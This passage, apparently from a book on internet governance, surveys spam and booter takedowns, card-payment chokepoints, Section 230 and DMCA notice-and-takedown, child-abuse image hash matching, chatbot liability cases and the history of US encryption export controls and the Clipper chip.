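Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million messages at the time. At that price, the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 and earned a tenth of that. The researchers concluded that the pharmacy's spam could be profitable only if Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves and so sent it at cost. If so, the business was vulnerable to any increase in its expenses.

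### Disconnecting McColo

A much bigger test came on 11 November 2008. McColo, a small hosting company in San Jose, California, hosted the machines that controlled several of the largest botnets. Security researchers had complained about it for a long time. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, sent their evidence to the two companies that connected McColo to the rest of the internet. Both cut it off within about a day. No court had ordered them to, and police made no arrests.

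Spam worldwide fell by between half and three-quarters, depending on who was measuring, a larger drop than any law or prosecution had ever achieved. Hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers were still infected and switched on, but they no longer received instructions on what to send.

The botnets' operators needed a few months to recover. McColo got a connection back for several hours that weekend through another provider, and the operators of one botnet, Rustock, used the time to direct their machines to a new server in Russia. The operators of another, Srizbi, had programmed infected machines that could not reach their server to generate new web addresses from the date and check them for orders. Researchers at the security firm FireEye worked out the same addresses and registered them first, but they had to keep paying for new ones and stopped after about two weeks. Srizbi's operators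 then registered the next batch and regained control. By March 2009 spam had returned to about its previous volume.

The companies that cut off McColo acted because a newspaper was about to name them. A hosting firm is easy to replace, and the next one may be in a country where reporters and regulators have no influence.

### Three banks

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for a part of the business that spammers could not easily replace. Selling a fake watch by email requires a botnet, a domain name, a web server, a supplier, a delivery service and a bank that will accept card payments for the merchant. Over three months in 2010, the team collected and followed the links in nearly a billion spam messages and identified the sites selling drugs, replica goods and software. Most of these sites were shopfronts for a few dozen sales programmes, which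 handled the products and payments and gave the spammer a commission.

The researchers then placed 120 orders, and for each one that went through they asked the card issuer which bank had collected the money. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and the Caribbean, handled the payments for 95% of the spam in the study.

A new domain name costs a few dollars and takes minutes to register. A new merchant account can take weeks and requires a deposit, and few banks will accept a business of this kind. Visa and MasterCard can also fine or expel a bank, whereas nobody has comparable power over a hosting company in Moldova.

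The sales were worth disrupting. In *Show Me the Money* (2011), Kanich, Weaver and colleagues noticed that the sales programmes numbered their orders in sequence. If a researcher placed an order numbered 50,000 and another a week later numbered 54,000, the programme had taken at most 4,000 orders that week. They estimated that seven leading pharmacies took up to 82,000 orders a month, and three software sellers up to 37,000. These are upper limits because some customers abandon an order after receiving a number.

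Owners of counterfeited brands soon used the same method. An investigator buys a fake product and notes which bank took the payment. The brand owner complains to the card network, which tells the bank to look into the merchant or face a fine. The bank closes the account, and often keeps the deposit and any recent takings for months. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, in *Priceless* (2012), followed what happened to the sellers. Sustained complaints from a few brand owners did serious damage, and one spammer wrote on a Russian forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Several programmes that sold pirated software gave up or could no longer take cards. Pharmacies held out longer by moving between banks, but they lost money at each closure. They also began vetting customers to keep out investigators, which drove away genuine buyers.

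Cutting off sellers' card payments was the most effective remedy anyone had found for spam selling goods, and private companies carried most of it out. It came about fifteen years after commercial spam began, and it worked because the sellers needed ordinary people to pay by card. It doesn't work against criminals who can make their victims pay in cryptocurrency, as ransomware gangs do, because they don't need a merchant account.

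### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for $10 to $20 a month. Many of the customers are teenagers who want to disconnect opponents from online games, and some have used booters to disrupt school exams.

In the most common method, the attacker's computer sends small requests to badly configured servers around the world, with the victim's address forged as the return address. The servers send their much larger replies to the victim, who sees traffic from thousands of machines but none from the attacker's. Network operators could prevent this by refusing to carry traffic with a forged return address. Engineers published instructions for doing so in 1998, but some operators still don't follow them, because the work costs them money and mostly protects other operators'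 customers.

Cutting off payments hurt this market too. After researchers reported booters' accounts to PayPal and the company closed them, only 11% of the PayPal customers of vDOS, a large booter, switched to Bitcoin. vDOS probably still stayed profitable until Israeli police arrested its operators in 2016.

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured the effect of police action on attacks for hire. They used decoy servers, made to look badly configured, that recorded each attempt to use them in an attack. They also copied down every week the running total of attacks that booters display to impress customers. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and the time of year, and then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions.

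In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. In the following weeks, attacks were about 32% below the expected level. The model's estimated effect on the logarithm of the number of attacks was −0.393, and e^−0.393 is about 0.68.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of a larger campaign, in which American, British and Dutch police seized 49 domains in December 2022 and another 13 in May 2023.

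| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hackers' forum, closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man linked to vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Courts sentence the makers of the Mirai botnet, autumn 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
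| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | None clear | None clear |

Collier and colleagues found the dips in attacks first and then matched them to events in the news, so they could more easily have credited an event with a fall that had some other cause. The differences between countries make this less of a worry. The Webstresser seizure had a clear effect in the United States and much of Europe but no significant effect in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled for four weeks, apparently in revenge.

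Police redirected the seized domains to a page run by Vu and colleagues, who could then count the visitors. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, usually under almost the same name. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, typically within two days. Nine of those had already lost a domain in December, and their operators set up a new one faster the second time.

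The operators still lost customers after the seizures. Visits to the sites that came back fell by 80 to 90%. Yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, so customers must have gone elsewhere or found other methods. Two large booters survived both waves, and they accounted for more than half of the attacks that sites reported. Attacks also often dip around Christmas, and two of the four datasets show a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers therefore treat their figure for the first wave as an upper limit. Some of them had helped the police by testing and ranking booters each week beforehand, so they had little reason to play down the results.

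The cheapest intervention, which cost a few thousand pounds, may have been the best value. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show people in the UK who searched for booters a warning that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising, but they stayed flat while the advertisements ran and began to climb again a few months after they stopped. Attacks on American targets kept rising throughout the campaign, and faster than before. Many young customers had believed that booters were legal or that nobody cared, and the warning seems to have put off some who were about to start. Similar campaigns later in other European countries had mixed results.

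In 2022 the agency also set up fake booters, which let visitors register and then told them they had reached the police. Posts on HackForums later warned about these traps. Fewer people on the forum claimed that attacks for hire were legal than had done so five years earlier. Some operators left the business, including one who advertised for ordinary programming work. Police seized another 27 booters in December 2024, shortly before the school holidays.

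## Illegal content and platform immunity

Email providers had reason to fight spam because it annoyed their customers. A company that hosts what strangers post has less reason to remove a libel or a pirated film, and may earn advertising money for as long as it stays up. Such a company, known in law as an intermediary, is still an obvious chokepoint, because the file sits on its servers while the person who posted it may be anonymous or abroad. In 1996 and 1998 Congress set rules for how far intermediaries are liable for what their users post, with one rule for copyright and another for almost everything else.

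### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for an anonymous message accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. The judge reasoned that Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive posts and so acted as a publisher, like a newspaper. An earlier court had excused CompuServe, a rival that didn't screen. Together, the two rulings made it legally safer for a company not to screen what its users wrote.

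Congress removed that penalty in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the key sentence, under which no provider of an online service counts as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. A separate clause protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith.

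In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected AOL from a lawsuit over posts it knew about. After the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone had anonymously used AOL to advertise T-shirts with jokes about the dead, and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. At one point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL took the advertisement down when he complained, but new ones appeared, and he sued AOL for acting too slowly. The judges reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, companies would delete whatever anyone complained about. Zeran said that AOL's records were too poor for him to find out who had posted the advertisements, so nobody was held liable for the harm.

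Judges later extended Section 230's protection to software that chooses what people see. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey of the cases by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a 2019 ruling that the law covered Facebook's algorithms even when they suggested posts by Hamas.

The rule let small websites carry reviews and comments without paying a lawyer to read each one, and much of the internet was built on that basis. But it took liability off the party that could most easily limit the damage and left it on posters whom victims often couldn't identify or make pay. Section 230 doesn't cover copyright or federal crimes, and a different system developed for each.

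### Takedown notices

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a company that hosts users' files is safe from copyright damages if it removes material when the owner complains. If a musician finds her song in a stranger's video, for example, she can complain to the host, which avoids damages by removing the video.

1. The video site must already have registered an agent to receive complaints, and must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.
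2. The musician sends the agent a notice that identifies the song and the address of the video. She states that she believes in good faith that nobody authorised the use, and declares under penalty of perjury that she may act for the copyright owner.
3. The site removes the video promptly. No judge has considered the claim, but a site that refuses risks losing its protection.
4. The site tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice declaring, also under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. The uploader must agree to let a federal court hear any lawsuit.
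5. The site forwards the counter-notice to the musician, and has to restore the video after 10 to 14 business days unless she has sued by then.

A musician who requests a removal risks perjury only if she lies about whom she represents, but an uploader who contests it must swear that the removal was wrong.

Software now sends most takedown notices. Copyright owners have asked Google to drop more than ten billion web addresses from its search results. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample from 108 million requests. About 4% targeted material that plainly wasn't the work in question, which implies more than four million such requests in the full set. About 28% had some feature that cast doubt on them, such as a possible fair use. Few uploaders sent counter-notices.

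YouTube also runs its own matching system, which makes nearly all the copyright claims on the site. YouTube recorded 729 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million and won 60% of the disputes, so by YouTube's account about 2.2 million claims were wrong. That is 0.3% of the total, but the true rate must be higher, because many people don't bother to object or are afraid to.

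Victims of bad takedown notices can sue, but it is hardly worth it. In 2007 Universal had YouTube remove a 29-second video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song. Lenz sued, and the parties settled in 2018.

Nobody can say how much piracy the notices prevented, partly because cheap legal streaming arrived in the same years. Copyright owners complain that new copies appear as fast as old ones are removed, and in 2020 the US Copyright Office concluded that the system had tilted against them. The act clearly made removal fast. A person without a lawyer can get a file removed within days, whether or not the complaint is right.

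### Matching pictures of child abuse

There is much less dispute about whether pictures of child sexual abuse are legal. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, and fair use is no defence. The difficulty was recognising them among billions of innocent photographs. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, produced PhotoDNA to do this.

PhotoDNA shrinks a picture to a standard size, converts it to greyscale and divides it into a grid. It measures how the brightness changes within each part of the grid and combines the measurements into a string of numbers called a hash. When someone uploads a photograph, the software compares its hash with those of known abuse pictures and reports a match if two are close enough. Resizing or recompressing a photograph barely alters its PhotoDNA hash, whereas changing a single pixel completely changes an ordinary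 file hash.

In the United States the list comes mainly from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a charity that Congress has made the clearing house for such reports. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before adding it. By the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

Federal law requires American companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they become aware of it. Since 2024 they must also report suspected online enticement and sex trafficking of children. The law does not require them to search for any of this. One reason is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. If the state forced companies to search, a court might treat them as agents of the police and exclude evidence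 they found without a warrant. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar, argued in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) that a federal settlement with a large platform over its failure to block such images had created this risk for prosecutions.

So the system depends on companies that choose to search. Just over 300 reported anything in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the reports. Privacy rules that took effect in December 2020 cast doubt on whether companies could lawfully scan messages in the European Union. Reports concerning the EU fell by about 58% until lawmakers passed a temporary exemption, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026.

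| Year | Reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|
| 1998 | About 3,000 |
| 2008 | Over 100,000 |
| 2014 | Over 1 million |
| 2018 | 18.4 million |
| 2023 | 36.2 million |
| 2024 | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 21.3 million |

These figures measure detection and are a poor guide to how much abuse there is. The campaign group Fight the New Drug notes that part of the fall in 2024 came from a new way of bundling reports about the same viral picture. NCMEC counted 29.2 million separate incidents that year, still seven million below the 2023 total.

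Matching limits one kind of harm, the repeated circulation of the same pictures. One child's images have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. In 2025 NCMEC sent companies more than 172,000 removal requests, and companies took 2.6 days on average to remove the material.

### What matching misses

A hash exists only after someone has found and reviewed the image. Matching therefore helps children whose abuse has already come to light, but it can't find children who appear only in images no one has reviewed. Companies reported 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique.

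Some companies also use software that guesses whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse, and its mistakes can be serious. In 2022 the New York Times reported that a San Francisco father had photographed his toddler's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google closed his account and reported him. Police cleared him, but Google didn't restore his account.

AI image generators can produce an unlimited number of pictures that are not on any list. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, but its *The Work Never Stops* (2026) explains that 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and contained nothing that police could act on. Most of Amazon's reports concerned possible abuse material in AI training data. The rest of the 1.5 million included more than 145,000 reports of people using AI tools to alter abuse files and more than 30,000 of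 people trying to generate such files from uploaded pictures and written prompts. AI-generated pictures also take up the time of investigators, who must work out whether there is a real child to find.

End-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can undo, prevents matching on a company's servers. Meta, the largest source of reports, began turning it on by default in its Messenger app in December 2023, which probably explains much of the missing seven million incidents. Proposals to scan messages on the phone before they are encrypted are part of the wider dispute over encrypted networks.

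### Arrests and overload

Shelby Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University interviewed police, platform staff and NCMEC employees for a 2024 study of the reporting system. Estimates of the share of American reports that led to an arrest ranged from about 5% to 8%. This is far above Eoyang's estimate of 0.3% for online crime, although the two figures measure different things. Officers told the Stanford team that they had too many reports to investigate and no good way to rank them. A report about someone who had shared a sick joke could look the same as one about a man who was abusing a child.

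Britain has some of the clearest evidence that the work protects children. Its National Crime Agency has reported that joint operations with the police lead to about 800 arrests and safeguard about 1,200 children each month. Reports from American companies provide many of the leads. German police have found that only about half of the reports they get from NCMEC concern anything criminal under German law.

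Companies add to the overload by sending poor reports. In 2025, more than a tenth of industry reports lacked the information needed to tell where the offence had happened. For a dozen companies, including Amazon's AI services, Character.AI and xAI, more than half of reports lacked it. NCMEC says that Amazon and xAI improved early in 2026. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025, some of which involved a child in imminent danger, so a delay in sorting reports can be serious.

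These pictures were on the web by the mid-1990s, roughly fifteen years before a usable matching tool was available. No figures show that abuse itself has fallen since.

### The retreat from immunity

Congress first narrowed Section 230 in 2018, with a law that exposed websites to liability for promoting prostitution or assisting sex trafficking. Federal agents had seized Backpage, the best-known site for commercial sex advertisements, days before the president signed the law. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that prosecutors had used the new offence once by 2021 and that much of the trade had moved to sites abroad.

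The European Union went further with its Digital Services Act, which has applied to all platforms since February 2024. A host is still not liable for users' material until it knows it is illegal, and governments may not make it monitor everything. But it must let anyone report illegal content, give reasons when it removes something, and, unless it is small, hear appeals. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, pay for outside audits and give researchers access to data. Belli complains that American law never required this. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Musk's platform X received the first, of €120 million, in December 2025, two years after the investigation began. One ground was that X had obstructed researchers' access to data.

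America's main change is the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove such an image and any identical copies after a valid request from the person shown (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). Each violation can cost a platform $53,088. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties and has opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply (FTC, 2026). It has also sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn photographs of clothed people into sexual images.

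The act copies the copyright system's removal on notice but leaves out the counter-notice and the oath. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that people would use it to remove lawful pictures and criticism. A platform that has 48 hours to decide and can be fined for refusing will probably remove the material before checking the complaint. Victims reasonably reply that strangers can copy an intimate picture thousands of times while lawyers exchange letters. Is Anyone Up?, a notorious site for such pictures, opened in 2010, so victims waited about sixteen years for a federal duty to remove them. It is too early to measure the act's effect.

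American courts have meanwhile been narrowing Section 230. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not protect TikTok when the app recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. In August 2026 another held that the law protects companies from liability but not from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the second ruling destroys most of the law's value, which lay in ending weak cases before the legal bills mounted. A small website may well settle a case it would have won. Meta could afford to fight, but in September it settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general for $17 billion, after they accused it of knowingly hooking children on its apps, according to *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* (Davy, 2026).

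### Whose words are a chatbot's?

Section 230 protects a company only from claims over information that someone else provided. The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system, but the user asked for it, and the system learned from text that other people wrote.

If a user asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a false accusation against a neighbour, the company has a good claim to immunity because the user supplied the accusation. The claim is weaker if the user asks who the neighbour is and the chatbot makes up a criminal conviction, because nobody else supplied it. Cases in between are harder, such as when a user asks for a persuasive advertisement for a fraud and the chatbot generates the promises.

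Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that AI companies should be protected and users held responsible, because the output depends entirely on users' instructions (GZERO Media, *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*). Miers conceded that it would be hard to win in court with this argument. AI companies could also argue that their models only remix existing text. *Defamation by chatbot*, an opinion article in the legal newspaper Daily Journal, gives the law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before, and this has never excused anyone from libel.

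Volokh has the stronger argument. The two lawmakers who wrote Section 230 have also said that it shouldn't cover chatbots, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was "even the right framework", according to Semafor. OpenAI's lawyers nonetheless invoked it in November 2025 against the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Lawler (2025) reported this in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*.

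The most detailed rulings so far concern advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), investors lost money on a nearly worthless Chinese stock after clicking on fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta's generative AI had written some of the false claims. The judge cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Meta's tool for an advertisement about earning 10% a week. The tool added lines, including one that promised an escape from living "paycheck to paycheck". The judge held that Section 230 wouldn't protect Meta if the investors could prove their allegations.

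On the same day, the same judge dismissed a near-identical case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because those plaintiffs had accused Meta only of spreading the advertisements through its algorithms. The outcome therefore depended on whether the company's system wrote any of the words. Another judge in the same court had held in 2024 that a platform doesn't lose its protection by using AI to moderate posts.

The Bouck investors still lost. In June the judge dismissed their case because blaming Meta for false statements that led them to buy shares made it a securities case, and federal law bars bringing such cases under state law. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, calls this a familiar pattern, in which the argument that gets a plaintiff past Section 230 defeats the rest of the claim.

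Something similar has happened with chatbots. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a libel case over a false answer from ChatGPT, without relying on Section 230. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that OpenAI's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the answer as fact, and that its efforts to reduce errors showed it hadn't been negligent. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations of sexual assault from its Bard chatbot, relying on ordinary libel law at this early stage of the case. According to Techdirt, a Munich court has ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers through the AI summaries above its search results, because the summaries are Google's own content.

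The next important ruling may concern Grok, xAI's chatbot. Around the start of 2026, users were using it to undress people in photographs, including children. Police have arrested several of these users, in some cases after X sent reports to NCMEC. In March, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* (Miller, 2026) suggests that the case could test the limits of Section 230. By July, xAI was suing one of its users over images made with Grok.

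## Export controls and key escrow for encryption

Most of the rules on illegal content came after people were already using the internet to spread it. With encryption, the US government tried control before release instead of build-then-police. From the mid-1970s until 2000, it tried to stop strong encryption from spreading by warning researchers, licensing exports and designing a version that officials could unlock. People who want to police AI after release, including Sinofsky, use the failure of this attempt as their main evidence, so it matters which parts failed and why.

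### Public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, almost nobody in the United States outside the government used encryption. The sender and the recipient needed to share a secret key in advance. An army could arrange this by courier, but strangers couldn't. If 1,000 people all wanted to write to each other privately, each pair would need its own key, for a total of 499,500 keys.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way around this. Each person makes two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the matching private key can unscramble it. A thousand people then need only a thousand pairs of keys, and they never have to meet.

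The next year three researchers at MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, built a working system on this idea, known as RSA after their initials. It relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but finding those two numbers from 3,233 takes trial and error, and in 1977 nobody knew a practical way to do it for numbers more than a hundred digits long. The MIT team offered to mail its paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

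Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains why the NSA had reasons to worry about published research on codes. Foreign governments might adopt codes the agency couldn't break, or notice that their existing ones were weak. The research might also help them attack American codes. Some American equipment still in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing new equipment to last until 2030.

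### The letter to the engineers

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference where his group would speak. Meyer warned that publishing work on encryption might break the arms-export rules, because these "modern weapons technologies" could have "more than academic effect". He gave only his home address, but reporters at the magazine *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

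Stanford's lawyer concluded that publishing was legal, but warned that a court might disagree. Hellman later recalled being told that the university would defend him if he was prosecuted but could not go to jail for him. Because the university would have found it harder to pay a student's legal bills, he presented his two students' papers at the conference in October while they stood beside him, and the government took no action.

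Vermeer describes the letter as a warning from the NSA, but according to Wallerstein, a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The government did act officially on patents. After George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret, threatening him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It imposed a similar order on three engineers in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, officials lifted both orders in 1978.

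The arms-export rules were a weak legal basis for stopping publication. According to *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019), the Justice Department concluded in 1980 that applying them to publications was unconstitutional.

### Voluntary review of papers

Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in the same month as Meyer's letter, first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but Congress had no interest. He then turned to persuasion, and in 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group that included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

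The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended instead that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could publish regardless of the panel's decision. Davida was the only member to object, on the ground that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

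By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The arrangement lasted about a decade. Inman later said it fell apart as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

Wallerstein explains that the review was workable because only a few dozen researchers worked in the field, most of them knew each other, and together they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency reviewing the papers also understood them. But two disputed papers in 46 is not much of a test, since nobody had to give up an important result and the most important results had come out before the review began. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through.

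### Arms rules and forty-bit keys

The government had more success controlling encryption products than papers. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence for each foreign customer. Licences could take weeks or months, and officials could refuse one even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

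*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes a 1992 deal in which the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, agreed on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. The deal set the terms for most of that decade. When the paper came out, Diffie was an engineer at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that would gain from looser rules.

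A key is a string of ones and zeros, and if the cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys one at a time. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992 a personal computer could try every 40-bit key in about a month. Trying every 56-bit key would have taken the same computer 65,536 (2^16) times as long, or about 5,500 years, although specialised machines could do it much faster.

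| Key length | Possible keys | Use and export status |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | Quick approval from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | The official US standard, DES. Officials often refused licences before 1997 and stopped requiring them in 1998 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | The government's Clipper chip, 1993 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | American version of the Netscape browser. Mostly free to export from 2000 |

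Diffie and Landau doubt that 40-bit keys pleased either side. They were too weak to protect a company's product plans, but they still hindered mass surveillance. An interception system has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording, and it can't select by content if the message is encrypted, even weakly. If most people encrypted their messages, the system would have to record far too many of them.

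Americans could legally use any encryption they liked within the United States, but the export rules weakened what they could buy. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Producing two versions of a program was expensive and let foreign customers know they were getting the worse one, so many companies sold the weak version everywhere or left encryption out. Froomkin (1996), in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, points out that Windows 95 had no encryption and that no strong encryption product had become a mass-market standard even in the United States. The big software companies were a chokepoint, in the sense used for spam and robocalls, and most obeyed without a fight because they had export sales to lose.

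The rules sometimes had absurd results. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the program code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk. In March 1996 it refused to let him export a stronger form of DES to an American-owned company's foreign office, which was staffed by Americans, according to EFF's *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive*. Until February 1996, Americans travelling abroad with encryption software on a laptop were technically exporting arms.

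### Pretty Good Privacy

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. Its keys were much longer than the export rules allowed. People uploaded it only to American sites, but copies soon spread abroad.

The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for about three years over possible export violations, and a federal grand jury in San Jose heard evidence, but prosecutors never charged him and gave no reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that one factor was MIT Press's publication of PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. Anyone abroad could buy the book, scan it and have the program. The government did not try to stop the sale, presumably because it expected to lose a free-speech case.

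PGP had no export revenue for officials to threaten. Prosecuting its author would not have removed existing copies, although the three-year investigation of him may have discouraged other programmers from releasing similar software.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a $1,000 device that would scramble ordinary telephone calls with DES. Officials feared that criminals would buy it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative and persuaded AT&T to use it, and the government promised to buy many of the new devices. The White House announced the result, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, gives a first-hand account in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

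The chip offered stronger encryption than DES, and products that contained it would be free to export. In return, the government would hold a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. It was meant to work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number and its own secret key. It splits the key into two parts, one for the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, and one for the Treasury. Neither part is any use alone.
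2. When two people start a secure call, their chips agree on a new 80-bit key for that call.
3. Each chip encrypts the call's key with its own secret key. It adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated partly from the call's key so that the other chip can detect tampering. It then encrypts the whole 128-bit package with a key that all Clipper chips share.
4. The chips exchange packages. Neither will decrypt the call until it has received a package with a correct checksum.
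5. Police with a warrant record the call and use the shared key to read the serial number, which they send to NIST and the Treasury.
6. The two agencies release their parts. The police put them together, recover the call's key and listen.

Once the police had a chip's secret key, they could also decrypt that phone's later calls. The NSA kept the chip's cipher, Skipjack, classified. A panel of outside experts examined Skipjack and estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of breaking it to fall to the cost of breaking DES at the time. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer, so the cost of computing, which was halving about every 18 months, would have to halve 24 times to make up the difference.

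NIST received 320 comments on the key escrow plan, of which two were favourable, and a CNN/Time poll in March 1994 found that 80% of Americans opposed it. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes an alliance of computer companies, privacy campaigners, and politicians from both parties that opposed the plan. Senator Patrick Leahy asked why a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys.

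The NSA gave Blaze a prototype computer card with a related chip and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He wondered how a chip checked that a package was genuine. The chip didn't have the other chip's secret key, so it couldn't check whether the encrypted key inside was real. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a random package would pass about once in 65,536 tries.

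A user could try random packages on his own chip until one passed the checksum, then send that one. The other phone would accept it and Skipjack would fully protect the call, but the police would find nonsense where the key should have been. At 20 tries a second, the search would take about 55 minutes. With a 32-bit checksum, it would have taken almost seven years.

The flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip was on the front page of the New York Times in the spring of 1994. NIST (1994) replied that the chip met its basic objective of giving people very secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps, and that no other technology did so. Kehl and colleagues call the flaw the final blow to Clipper. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even without the flaw. In his view, a database of everyone's keys would have been an irresistible target for spies, and the scheme required a special chip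 for encryption that software could soon do for almost nothing. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip.

### The end of the controls

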